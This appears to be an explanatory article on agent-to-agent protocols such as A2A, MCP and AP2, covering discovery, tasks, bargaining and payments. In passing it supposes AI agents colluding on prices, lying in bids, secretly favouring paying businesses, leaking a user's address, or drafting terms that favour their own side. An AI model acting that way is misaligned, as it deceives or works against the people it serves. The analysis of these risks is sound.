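# Agent-to-agent protocols and the safety of interacting AI agents

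## What is an agent-to-agent protocol, and who uses one?

An agent-to-agent protocol is a published set of message formats and rules that AI agents from different makers use to find each other and exchange work. The best-known example is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025. It is now an open standard that anyone may implement. For example, another company's assistant can find a travel company's A2A agent, ask for a hotel room and receive a booking, even if engineers at the two companies have never worked together.

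An *agent* here is a program that uses a language model to plan, acts through tools such as a search engine or a payment form, observes the result, and repeats until it finishes the job. People draw the line between agents and ordinary chatbots in different places. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, included a system only if it could work with little supervision, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change something outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions across many kinds of task. A chatbot that only answers questions doesn't meet the third condition.

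An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to individuals, groups and other entities. In the hotel booking, the traveller is the principal of the assistant, and the travel company is the principal of the other agent. The traveller wants a cheap room and the company wants a margin, so the two agents can work against each other even if each is loyal to its principal. A *multi-agent system* is any set of agents that interact and adapt their behaviour to one another. One company may own all of them, or each may act for a different principal.

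A *protocol* is the set of rules that makes agents' messages intelligible to each other. HTTP, for example, specifies what requests between browsers and websites look like and what replies may follow, but not the content of the page. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of agent protocols, asks whether agents can reach each other, whether they use the same format, and whether they mean the same thing by it. The survey credits A2A with a layer for each. Luca Muscariello, a Cisco engineer quoted in the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), claimed less for it. He called A2A "the syntactic layer" and saw richer semantics as work still to do. His description seems better, because two agents can exchange valid messages about a "flexible" booking and have different refund terms in mind.

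### Counting the connections

Suppose that 20 client agents, which request work, each need to reach 30 remote agents, which do it. Without a standard, engineers must write a separate link for every pair, or 20 × 30 = 600 links. With a standard, they implement it once for each agent, or 20 + 30 = 50 implementations. For *m* client agents and *n* remote agents, the number falls from *m* × *n* to *m* + *n*. Adding a thirty-first remote agent would take 20 new links without the standard and one implementation with it. The A2A Protocol project makes the same case in *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), which says that developers who wanted to hand work between agents from different frameworks used to write the code from scratch for every new pairing.

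This arithmetic slightly overstates the benefit of a standard. It assumes that every client wants to connect to every remote agent, which is rarely true, and that one implementation takes about as much work as one custom link. With two clients and two remote agents, a standard saves no work, because it replaces four links with four implementations. A company that builds both the client and the remote agent can also connect them however it likes. The argument for a standard is strongest when there are many independent parties.

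### Tools and other agents

A2A connects an agent to other agents, while the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which is probably better known, connects an agent to tools and data. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) gives a travel example that uses both protocols.

A user asks an assistant to book a trip. The assistant reads the user's calendar through MCP. It then reads the public description of an AI travel agent and hands over the booking through A2A. The travel agent makes the reservation in a booking system through MCP and passes the user's name and dates to a hotel's agent through A2A.

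The calendar is a tool that returns its entries and has no part in the planning. The travel agent chooses among options, and it may ask a question, take hours, or hand part of the job to another agent, as it does here. It can also keep its reasoning, memory and tools private, so that the client sees only its declared abilities and its results. A2A's designers call this principle *opaque execution*. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes MCP as answering the question "what can an agent do?" and leaving open how agents should deal with each other. A drawback of delegation is that it spreads personal data. In this example, the user dealt with one assistant, but the user's name and dates ended up with the travel agent, the hotel agent and the booking system.

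Developers do not always follow this division of labour. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the sample agents from IAB Tech Lab, a standards body for online advertising, mainly use MCP and use A2A only for conversational queries. An agent reached through MCP can look like an ordinary tool to its caller.

### From Google project to common standard

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with the backing of more than 50 technology companies. On 23 June it handed the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, so that no single vendor would control it. By then more than 100 companies supported A2A, according to the Linux Foundation (2025). In August 2025 IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) merged into A2A.

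Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed on 12 March 2026. It introduced cryptographic signatures that let a client check who issued an agent's description. In August 2026 A2A moved within the Linux Foundation to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already housed MCP. That foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members at its launch in December 2025 to more than 250, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Its backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

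*The Agent Interoperability Landscape* treats 2025 as a year of consolidation among agent protocols, and the ACP merger fits that description. Some neighbours remain, with rather different aims:

- The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is a design for an open internet of agents, in which each agent proves its identity through decentralised identifiers and needs no central registry.
- AGNTCY, which Cisco created and later gave to the Linux Foundation, supplies the infrastructure around agents (a directory, identity, messaging and monitoring) and works together with A2A.
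- Agora lets agents settle on formats of their own: they begin in plain language and write down a fixed format once a type of exchange becomes frequent.

### How much do people use A2A?

By April 2026 the Linux Foundation counted more than 150 organisations supporting A2A, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services had all built it into their cloud platforms. The cloud support is substantial evidence of adoption, because a customer of any of the three can run an A2A agent without writing the underlying protocol code. The number of supporters is much weaker evidence, since an organisation can support a standard just by lending its name. *Google A2A Protocol in 2026*, a developer's assessment, also objects that a long list of supporters does not show that most developers use the protocol deeply in production.

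In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues examined 22 AI firms: the ten largest technology companies, the ten most valuable AI companies on a Forbes list, and two makers of popular chatbots missing from those rankings, xAI and DeepSeek. They were studying privacy controls but also recorded which protocols the firms used. Five of the 22 used A2A in their own products, and 16 used MCP. This is the source of the common claim, repeated by Rijo, that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. When Kochar and colleagues also counted partner platforms and third-party packages, the totals rose to 12 for A2A and 18 for MCP, though the evidence for three of the 12 (Apple, Meta and Databricks) was minimal.

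The figure describes 22 very large or very valuable companies, not the AI industry as a whole, and a study of public documents will miss whatever they run in private. No other agent-to-agent protocol turned up at more than one of the companies, so A2A has little competition from other protocols of its kind, but it is unclear how many firms need one yet.

Download counts suggest that far more of them need tools. An audit on the site veda.ng found that the Python package for A2A had about 14 million downloads in the 30 days to 9 August 2026, and the one for MCP about 328 million. Both counts are inflated because automated builds download the same package repeatedly, but that can't explain such a wide gap. The audit's JavaScript comparison, 803 monthly downloads for A2A against 198 million for MCP, isn't useful evidence because it tracked a package called "a2a", and the project publishes its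 official JavaScript kit under a different name. MCP is also growing very fast. Tool calls through OpenAI in August 2026 ran at 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

The same audit looked for an Agent Card, the public file in which an A2A agent describes itself, on 28 prominent consumer and business domains and found none. This result matters more for A2A than it would for MCP, because MCP has a central registry, whereas A2A relies on each agent to publish its own description (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025, *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*). But prominent websites may be among the least likely to have cards. A shop or a bank that publishes one invites strangers' software to act on its systems, which is a much bigger step than putting up a web page. The risk is smaller for companies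 that already sell access to their software through programming interfaces, and some of them do publish cards. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, from APIs.io, a directory of such companies, lists 421 providers with a card and grades 258 of them as conforming to version 1.0.

Developers' accounts agree with the arithmetic of links. *Google A2A Protocol in 2026* argues that many agent demonstrations of 2025 needed better prompts, tools, permissions, retry logic and logs, not A2A. That is to be expected where a single team writes every agent. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, found A2A useful when three of the specialist agents that made up their assistant had to move out of a shared program and run separately. Using A2A for all three spared them from writing a private set of rules for each, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*.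 They would choose the protocol again, although it had gaps, such as not carrying the identity of the person making a request.

However, the agents in Eon's case all belonged to Eon. This evidence suggests that the standard has beaten its rivals and is used mostly inside companies and between partners who already know each other. The open market in which strangers' agents find and hire one another exists only in a few places.

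### Three ways for interaction to fail

A shared format guarantees only that agents can read each other's messages. Hammond and colleagues classify what can still go wrong by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goal.

*Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate by agents that share a goal. For example, all drivers want to avoid a crash, and either side of the road works if everyone drives on it, but a mixture of the two causes crashes. Hammond and colleagues tested a version of this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an outdated OpenAI model. They trained one copy on American driving rules, which say to move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which say to move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

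*Conflict* is a failure to cooperate by agents whose goals differ but leave room for mutual gain. Hammond and colleagues use the word for much more than fighting. It includes any outcome that the parties could have improved for at least one of them without making any other worse off (in economists' terms, an outcome off the Pareto frontier). For example, if several fishing fleets each take a little more than the stock can bear, they end up with no fish, though every fleet would have done better under a common limit. This can happen even when each agent does exactly what its principal wants.

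*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, typically among sellers in a market. Drivers benefit when neighbouring petrol stations compete on price. But if each station's pricing program learns that cutting its price only leads the others to cut theirs, prices can stay high without any agreement, and drivers pay more. Hammond and colleagues use the German petrol market as their example.

They expect miscoordination to decrease as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' goals and which more capable agents could make worse.

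## How does one agent hand a task to another?

Suppose a traveller asks a planning agent how to drive from Mountain View to San Francisco airport without paying tolls. The planner has no maps, so it hands the question to a route agent that belongs to another company. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developer's guide that uses nearly the same example, reduces the protocol to four objects. An Agent Card describes the remote agent, a task is the unit of work, messages are what the two agents send each other, and artifacts contain the results.

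### Reading the Agent Card

The planner is the client agent here, and it starts by fetching the route agent's Agent Card. The card is a file in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. It sits at a fixed path on the company's domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, so a client that knows the domain also knows where to look. Here is a simplified version of the sample card in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, with ellipses in place of the domain and the login details:

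```json
{
  "name": "Route Planner",
  "description": "Plans driving routes with live traffic data.",
  "version": "1.2.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0", "url": "…/rpc"},
    {"protocolBinding": "GRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0", "url": "…/grpc"},
    {"protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0", "url": "…/json"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true},
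  "securitySchemes": {"google": "…"},
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "find-route",
      "name": "Route finder",
      "description": "Finds the fastest drive between two places.",
      "tags": ["maps", "traffic"],
      "examples": ["Get me to the airport without tolls"]
    }
  ]
}
```

A version 1.0 card can have 14 fields, eight of which are required. The example has all eight plus one optional field, `securitySchemes`. The planner's language model reads the free text, especially the skills, to judge whether this agent suits the job.

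The fixed path works only if everyone uses the same one, and A2A changed it in July 2025. A year later, Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, looked for cards on 20,185 web hosts from a catalogue of software interfaces and found 65 providers that had one. Fifteen of them still used the old path, which a client that follows version 1.0 wouldn't check. Some of the other cards led to MCP servers, so a card doesn't prove that the agent behind it uses A2A.

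A fixed path is also no help to a planner that doesn't know which domain to try, and trying domains at random would rarely find a card. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports a probe of 36.1 million domains that found 310 public cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. The A2A project's guide, *Agent Discovery in A2A*, describes two alternatives. A developer can give the client the card's address in advance, or the client can search a registry, which is a catalogue of cards. But A2A does not define how a client should query a registry. Google Cloud's registry, for example, has its own interface (*Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint*), and a client written for it would probably need new code to search another registry.

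The route company can also sign its card. Its software puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that the same card always produces the same bytes. It then computes a signature from those bytes with a private key. The planner puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one letter of the description.

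Signing is optional, and a signature shows only who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed card can still make false claims about what the agent does. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, describes the card as "self-asserted" and as the only basis for trust in everything that follows.

### Connecting and logging in

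The sample card lists three types of connection, which A2A calls bindings. JSON-RPC sends each request as a named function call written in JSON, gRPC uses a compact binary format, and HTTP+JSON uses ordinary web requests. All three must offer the same functions, so the choice depends on convenience and speed. The route agent lists them in its order of preference, and the planner uses the first one it supports. A planner that supports only gRPC and HTTP+JSON would use gRPC.

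The planner must also state which version of A2A it uses in a header on every request. If it omits the header, the route agent must assume version 0.3, not the latest. An agent that supports only 1.0 then returns an error. It can avoid this by supporting both versions and listing them on its card, which seems sensible for now. The integration company MuleSoft moved its connector to 1.0 on 3 August 2026, according to its *A2A Connector Release Notes*, but the cloud data company Eon was still on 0.3 in late August.

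Next, the planner logs in using a method listed on the route agent's card, unless the card requires no login. A2A supports five methods: API keys, standard HTTP authentication, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect and mutual TLS, in which both computers present certificates. A2A doesn't supply credentials, so the planner must get them some other way (its company might open an account with the route company, for example) and send them with every request. An agent can therefore read a stranger's card immediately but may need a business relationship before it can give the stranger work. Once logged in, the planner may be able to fetch a longer card that lists skills missing from the public one.

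### Sending the request

The planner now sends a message asking for a toll-free route to the airport. A message has one or more parts, and each part holds text, a file, a link to a file or structured data.

The route agent can respond with a message or a task. If the planner had only asked whether the agent covers California, a single message would complete the exchange. Working out a route takes longer, so the agent creates a task and returns it with an identifier. Only the remote agent can create task identifiers. It can also issue a context identifier, which groups the tasks and messages of one conversation.

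The specification is less clear about how long the planner has to wait for this response. One passage requires the route agent to respond immediately, but another requires it to wait until the task finishes or pauses, unless the planner has set the `returnImmediately` option. Ghumare treats waiting as the default and finds that it surprises almost everyone who builds a first client. Waiting is fine for a five-second answer, but a twenty-minute job will often outlast the connection.

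### Following the task

If the planner doesn't wait, it can follow the task in three ways:

- With *polling*, the planner asks for the task's state at intervals. This works even behind a firewall that blocks incoming connections, but it wastes requests. For a two-minute job, asking every five seconds takes 24 requests, and most of them bring no news.
- With *streaming*, the planner keeps a connection open and the route agent sends each change as it happens. If the connection breaks, the planner can reconnect and get the current state, though it may have missed messages in between.
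- With a *webhook*, the planner registers a web address of its own and the route agent sends changes there. This suits jobs that take hours, because neither side has to keep a connection open. The route agent must attempt each delivery at least once and may deliver the same update twice, so the planner has to cope with duplicates.

Streaming and webhooks are available only if the card declares them, as the sample card does.

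The route agent may find that it needs more information. Suppose it wants to know which terminal the traveller is flying from. It pauses the task and sends a status message, which in simplified form looks like this:

```json
{
  "statusUpdate": {
    "taskId": "route-41",
    "contextId": "trip-7",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {"parts": [{"text": "Which terminal?"}]}
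    }
  }
}
```

The planner finds the answer, or asks the traveller for it, and replies with the same task identifier. The route agent then carries on.

A task can also pause for authorisation. For example, if the traveller also wants a parking space, the route agent may need someone's approval to pay for it. The route agent then explains what it needs, and the planner can arrange the approval, refuse, negotiate or ask a person. If the planner is working for a third agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain. Any credential should go straight to the agent that asked for it, outside the A2A messages, because otherwise every agent along the chain could read it. Ghumare adds that pausing a task does not itself grant any authorisation, and that a credential from one pause does not automatically cover later requests on the same task.

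When the route agent finishes, it attaches the route to the task as an artifact and marks the task completed. Results belong in artifacts because A2A doesn't guarantee that every message will arrive or that the remote agent will keep a copy of it.

### The task as a state machine

A state machine is a system that is always in exactly one of a fixed set of states, with rules about how it may move between them. An A2A task has nine possible values:

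| State | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | Active | The remote agent has acknowledged the task |
| Working | Active | The remote agent is working on it |
| Input required | Interrupted | The remote agent needs more information |
| Authorisation required | Interrupted | The remote agent needs a credential or an approval |
| Completed | Final | The remote agent reports success |
| Failed | Final | The remote agent stopped with an error |
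| Cancelled | Final | The task ended early at the client's request |
| Rejected | Final | The remote agent declined the task, at the start or later |
| Unspecified | None | The state is unknown |

A task typically goes from submitted to working to completed, and enters an interrupted state whenever the remote agent needs something. A task can never leave a final state. If the planner sends another message to a completed task or tries to subscribe to its updates, it gets an `UnsupportedOperationError`, and if it tries to cancel the task, it gets a `TaskNotCancelableError`. So if the traveller sees the route and decides to avoid the bridge as well, that change needs a new task. The planner can give the new task the same context identifier and refer to the old one, to show the route agent what the traveller wants to change.

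The planner can request the cancellation of a running task, but A2A does not guarantee that it will be canceled. If the planner requests a task that belongs to another client, it gets the same `TaskNotFoundError` as for a task that doesn't exist. This is deliberate, because different errors would let unauthorized clients find out which tasks exist.

The remote agent's stream must contain either a single direct reply or a task followed by updates to that task. According to Ghumare, the server software accepted mixtures of the two under version 0.3 but now raises an error, and this is the most common problem when developers move to 1.0.

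The nine values leave out some things a client might want to know. If the route agent delegates the traffic forecast to a third company, the planner still sees only "working". *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposal for reporting what agents are doing, keeps A2A's states and adds others, including states for delegated work, tasks waiting for a person's approval, and tasks that have run out of time. A2A has no separate state for a timeout, so a planner that needs the route by noon has to track the deadline itself.

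### What the client cannot see

The planner sees only the card, the states, the messages and the artifact. Under the principle of opaque execution, the route agent doesn't have to reveal anything else, including how it found the route or which language model it runs on.

Companies have good reasons to want this opacity. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* cites data privacy and intellectual property as two of them. The route company can sell routes without showing its traffic data or methods to a possible competitor. Opacity also makes agents easier to maintain, because the company can replace its language model without clients having to change anything.

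But the client has to take a lot on trust. A planner with a map could check that the route ends at the airport and avoids toll roads, but not whether the routing agent used live traffic data, favoured roads past businesses that pay for the detour, or shared the traveller's home address. This is a bigger problem when the client can't judge the result either. For example, a bad summary of a contract may go unnoticed for longer than a bad route, which soon becomes obvious to the driver.

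A2A allows agents to reveal more. Eon's engineers say an A2A agent returns a whole turn, including its reasoning, tool calls and progress as well as its answer. This helps with finding honest mistakes, but it can't show whether the agent is honest, because the agent itself supplies the account. People who hire contractors have a similar problem and deal with it through references, contracts and courts, none of which A2A provides.

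### What A2A leaves undefined

*SoK* (2026), a survey of infrastructure for agents that trade with each other, divides a paid task into six stages: discovery, negotiation, execution, verification, settlement and disputes. A2A covers part of discovery and lets a client follow the execution, but it has very little for negotiation, verification, settlement or disputes.

The first gap is how to choose between agents. Suppose the planner finds two route agents, both advertised on their cards as offering the fastest drive. A2A has no standard vocabulary for skills and no ratings, so the planner's language model has to compare the advertisements, or a developer has to decide in advance. Ghumare calls the examples on a card "closer to product copy than to documentation".

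A2A also has no rules for bargaining. The two agents can agree on which formats to exchange, such as text or images, but the protocol doesn't define an offer, counteroffer or acceptance. They could negotiate a price in ordinary messages, but nothing in the format would show which message commits the company. Separate protocols handle payment. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that A2A also doesn't cover the legal relationship between the two organisations.

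A2A also does not define what counts as a good result. The remote agent itself decides whether its work is "completed". If the route turns out to include a toll bridge, the planner can open a new task to complain, but A2A has no state for a client to accept or dispute a result.

Developers can add such rules on top. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), a proposal for nuclear licensing, does this for formal submissions to a regulator. The agent summarises what it is about to submit, and the task can't reach "completed" until an authorised person has signed it cryptographically. The signature shows that a responsible person approved the submission, but not that the submission is correct.

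A general standard can reasonably leave these things out. A good route, a good translation and a good legal opinion have little in common, and a protocol that defined all three would take years to write. But companies that need these rules have to agree on private additions, each of which takes extra code on both sides. This brings back some of the pairwise work that a standard is supposed to save.

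### What Eon learned

Eon's assistant, Buzz, answers questions about a company's data. About twenty of its specialist agents run inside one program and don't need A2A. Eon uses the protocol for an agent with credentials that Buzz should not have, for one that interprets the customer's data, and for agents that customers build, whose code Eon never sees. Eon's engineers could have written private connections to the first two, but not to the customers' agents, which didn't exist yet.

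The Agent Card helped Eon's engineers more than any other part of the protocol, Rachel Neriya Schifter of Eon writes on the Agentic AI Foundation's blog. Buzz turns each card into a tool description for its language model, so the card's skills and examples determine when Buzz sends that agent a question. To add an agent, an administrator pastes in its address and credentials, and Buzz can use it for the next question without any change to Eon's code. The engineers added a switch for agents that should respond only when a user names them.

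This is good evidence that a model can route questions by reading cards. But an administrator had already decided to trust each of these agents, so it doesn't show that cards are enough to choose among agents that no one has vetted.

The biggest gap was *provenance*, a record of where an answer came from that lets a second person check it. In the engineers' example, an agent answers that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week. To check that figure, a colleague would need to know, for example, which data the agent queried and what it counted as a success. A2A doesn't require the answer to include any of this. The missing identity of the person asking also matters, because teams at Eon can define a term such as "active customer" differently.

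Eon's engineers solved the provenance problem with an extension, which is A2A's official way to add fields. Their extension, DataContext, travels alongside the text of the answer. The A2A specification includes a similar example, an extension that attaches a list of sources to a research summary. However, a program can use DataContext only if its developers already know what it means, because there is no public registry where they can look it up. The engineers would like one. In the meantime, they advise other teams to decide early how to carry provenance and identity, and warn that A2A added ways for their own system to fail.

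Eon could settle this alone for the agents it had built, but the planner and the route agent belong to different companies, which would first have to agree on an extension. Without one, the traveller may get a route and have no way to find out how old its traffic data is.

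## How do agents bargain and reach agreements?

A2A carries messages between agents but doesn't define an offer or an acceptance. Computer scientists had worked on that problem decades earlier. In 1980 Reid Smith published the Contract Net Protocol, a set of rules by which one computer in a network finds another to do a job. Suppose a planning agent needs a contract translated by Friday. Under Smith's rules the exchange has four steps:

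1. *Announce.* The planner sends the job to the translation agents it knows. The announcement describes the task, who may bid, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes.
2. *Bid.* Each translator that wants the job replies with a bid.
3. *Award.* The planner compares the bids and gives the job to one translator.
4. *Report.* The translator sends back progress and then the result.

The agent that wins a job can announce part of it to other agents, which creates a delegation chain. An A2A client could imitate the whole process by sending the same question to three remote agents and comparing their replies.

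Smith had in mind machines that share a goal, such as a network of sensors tracking vehicles, and so have no reason to lie in a bid. Translation agents that belong to competing companies do have a reason to lie, so the planner also needs a rule about money.

### A price that rewards honest bids

Say the job would cost the three translators $30, $40 and $55. If the planner pays the winner whatever it bid, the cheapest translator will want to bid just under $40. But it doesn't know its rivals' costs, and if it overestimates them, it loses a job it could have done most cheaply.

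The economist William Vickrey proposed a way around this in 1961. In the version for buyers, the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. If the translators bid honestly, the first one wins, receives $40 and makes a $10 profit.

No translator can do better by misstating its costs. If a translator with cost *c* wins and the lowest rival bid is *m*, its profit is *m* − *c*, which doesn't depend on its own bid. Its bid only decides whether it wins, and bidding *c* ensures that it wins exactly when the job is profitable. If the first translator bids $35, it still receives $40, and if it bids $45, it loses the job to the second. If the second translator bids $25, it wins and receives $30, but loses $10.

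This argument holds only if the translators act separately. If the second one agrees to stay out, the next-lowest bid is $55, so the planner pays $15 more and the first translator's profit rises from $10 to $25. The first translator can pay the second up to $15 to stay out, and the second would otherwise have earned nothing. Sellers that meet repeatedly may reach a similar result without an explicit deal.

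If only the planner sees the bids, it can cheat too, by inventing a bid of $31 and paying $31. And the lowest bid is a good choice only if the translators' claims about their abilities are true. So even with a clever pricing rule, the parties still need records they can check.

### Promises that outsiders can check

In the 1990s researchers tried to standardise the messages themselves. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) and its successor FIPA-ACL, from a standards body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, gave every message a label for what its sender was doing: asking, informing, requesting, proposing, agreeing, refusing. In simplified form, the second translator's bid might look like this:

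```text
(propose
  :sender translator-2
  :receiver planner
  :in-reply-to call-9
  :content "translate contract-17 by Friday for $40")
```

A label is useful only if both sides agree on what it means. FIPA-ACL defined the labels by the sender's state of mind. For example, an agent that "informs" another of something must believe it and intend the other agent to believe it too.

Munindar Singh objected to this approach in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998). Nobody outside an agent can inspect its beliefs, so nobody can tell whether it is following the standard. An agent that lies violates the definition of "inform", but its messages look exactly like those of an honest agent. This is a serious problem in a market, though it matters little inside a single laboratory.

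Singh instead proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. In notation from Singh's later work, a commitment has the form C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). When the planner accepts the bid above, this creates C(translator, planner, payment of $40, translation by Friday). If the log records the payment but no translation by Friday, anyone who can read it can tell that the translator broke the commitment, whatever it believed or intended. The two sides still need a test for whether a bad translation counts as a translation.

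Language models have removed much of the need for labels. A model can understand "I could do $40, or $35 if you can wait until Monday" without a standard for deadlines and discounts. But free text makes it harder to tell when two agents have actually agreed. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents haggled in ordinary English, and another model had to read each round to decide whether the buyer had accepted. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market designed at Microsoft, avoided this problem. Agents could chat freely, but an offer was a separate kind of message with items and prices, and a payment had to name the offer it accepted.

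Singh's objection still applies and is, if anything, stronger now. Developers could inspect an older agent's store of beliefs, but a language model has no such store, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. A2A's opaque execution also hides that reasoning from the other agent.

### Agents that write their own protocol

Free text is also slow and expensive, because a model has to read and write every message. Agora, a protocol related to A2A, tries to keep the flexibility of language without using a model for every message. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem Agora addresses as a trilemma between versatility, efficiency and portability. Plain language can express anything but is expensive to process, while a fixed format is cheap to run but engineers have to write and install it.

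Under Agora, a travel assistant and a hotel agent that often deal with each other might write a *protocol document* for bookings. It could specify that a request contains a date, a number of nights and a maximum price, and that a reply contains a room, a price and an expiry time. Ordinary code can then handle routine messages, and the agents go back to plain language when something unusual comes up. Each document has a unique identifier, and agents that have never interacted can reuse the document.

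This could fill some of the gaps in A2A, since two agents could write down what counts as an acceptance or when a refund is due. However, Anbiaee and colleagues point out that Agora's design assumes cooperative agents and has no explicit threat model. This is a serious limitation for bargaining, because a hotel's agent could draft a document whose standard refund terms favour the hotel, and the assistant's principal might never read it.

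### Who signs for a purchase?

Payment protocols are closer to what Singh wanted because they produce signed records. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an extension to A2A. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* starts from the premise that today's payment systems are built for a person clicking "buy" on a trusted website.

Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for at most $1,000, and then goes to bed. AP2 handles the purchase through *mandates*, which are signed statements of what the agent may do.

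Before going to bed, the user signs two open mandates. The checkout mandate limits what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate limits how much it may spend and from which account. The user signs on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run ordinary code, not a language model. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.

When the tickets appear, the merchant signs a checkout that lists the seats and the price. The agent then signs two closed mandates for this specific purchase. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the seats or the price. The merchant's software checks the purchase against the user's limits. The credential provider, AP2's term for the company that holds the user's card details, checks the payment against those limits before releasing the details. The process is simpler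 if the user is awake, because the user sees the final checkout and approves it directly.

| Record | Who signs it | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant | The merchant offered these goods at this price |
| Open mandates | User | The user let this agent buy within these limits |
| Closed mandates, user absent | Agent | The agent approved this purchase |
| Closed mandates, user present | User | The user approved this purchase |
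| Receipts | Merchant and payment processor | They accepted or rejected the purchase and the payment |

The merchant's signed checkout is very nearly a commitment in Singh's sense, because it is public to the parties, specifies what the merchant owes, and doesn't require anyone to know what the merchant's agent was thinking. The user's side is a little weaker than the table suggests, because AP2 also allows a verifier to rely on a trusted list of agent providers instead of the user's own signature.

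These records don't show whether the purchase was a good one. If the agent pays $950 for seats that another site sells for $400, every signature is still valid. AP2 also doesn't specify how to resolve disputes, though the records can serve as evidence. And it doesn't yet cover a shopping agent passing its mandate to another shopping agent, which a delegation chain would need.

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the handover to 28 April 2026, when the alliance set up working groups on agent authentication and on payments. Version 0.2, released with the donation, added purchases in the user's absence, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, though the version number suggests the protocol is still at an early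 stage.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), developed by OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, keeps more of the existing checkout process. According to the protocol's site, the agent sends the merchant a payment token, and the merchant charges it through its own payment provider and creates the order. The token is evidence of permission to charge, but is not by itself a signed record of what the user asked the agent to buy.

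ACP reached real merchants before its rivals, through Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, but has since lost ground. OpenAI ended Instant Checkout in March 2026 after about five months, according to Lumar's *ACP*, a reference page from a web analytics vendor. Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce where we are now* reports that Walmart had found the results disappointing and decided to put its own shopping agent inside ChatGPT. Josef (2026), in *OpenAI’s agentic commerce shift*, describes the change more favorably, as a move to a more scalable model in which the AI finds the product and the merchant runs the checkout. The protocol itself survives. Stripe's *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce* counts four releases, with additions such as limited-scope tokens and built-in buyer authentication. But Lumar found no merchants advertising ACP support in the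 proposed standard place when it checked in October 2026. This is weak evidence of disuse, because the standard place is still only a proposal.

x402 is for payments between machines, often very small ones. It takes its name from an old web status code, 402, which means "payment required". An agent asks a server for some data, the server replies with a price and an address, and the agent signs a transfer, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and asks again. The signature proves that whoever controls the wallet approved the transfer. It doesn't prove who that is, or that the data was worth having. AP2's documentation includes a sample that combines the two protocols, so that a user's mandate stands behind an x402 payment.

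PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will. Interest in agent shopping is growing. In Roberts's *AI agents are shopping like never before* (2026), Mastercard's head of product calls the arrival of personal agents such as Meta's Muse a "turning point", though Mastercard sells payment tools for agents and would benefit if that were true.

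### Can agents find a good offer?

Signed records help after agents make a deal. Most of the evidence on whether agents strike good deals in the first place comes from simulations.

Bansal and colleagues built a market with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents, which stood for Mexican restaurants or building contractors. All the data was synthetic. Each customer wanted certain items and certain amenities, such as outdoor seating, and got nothing from a purchase that lacked any of them. The researchers scored a purchase as

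utility = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items. For example, if a dish costs $11 on average, its value is $22. A customer who gets it for $10 at a restaurant with outdoor seating gains $12. Without the seating, the customer loses the $10.

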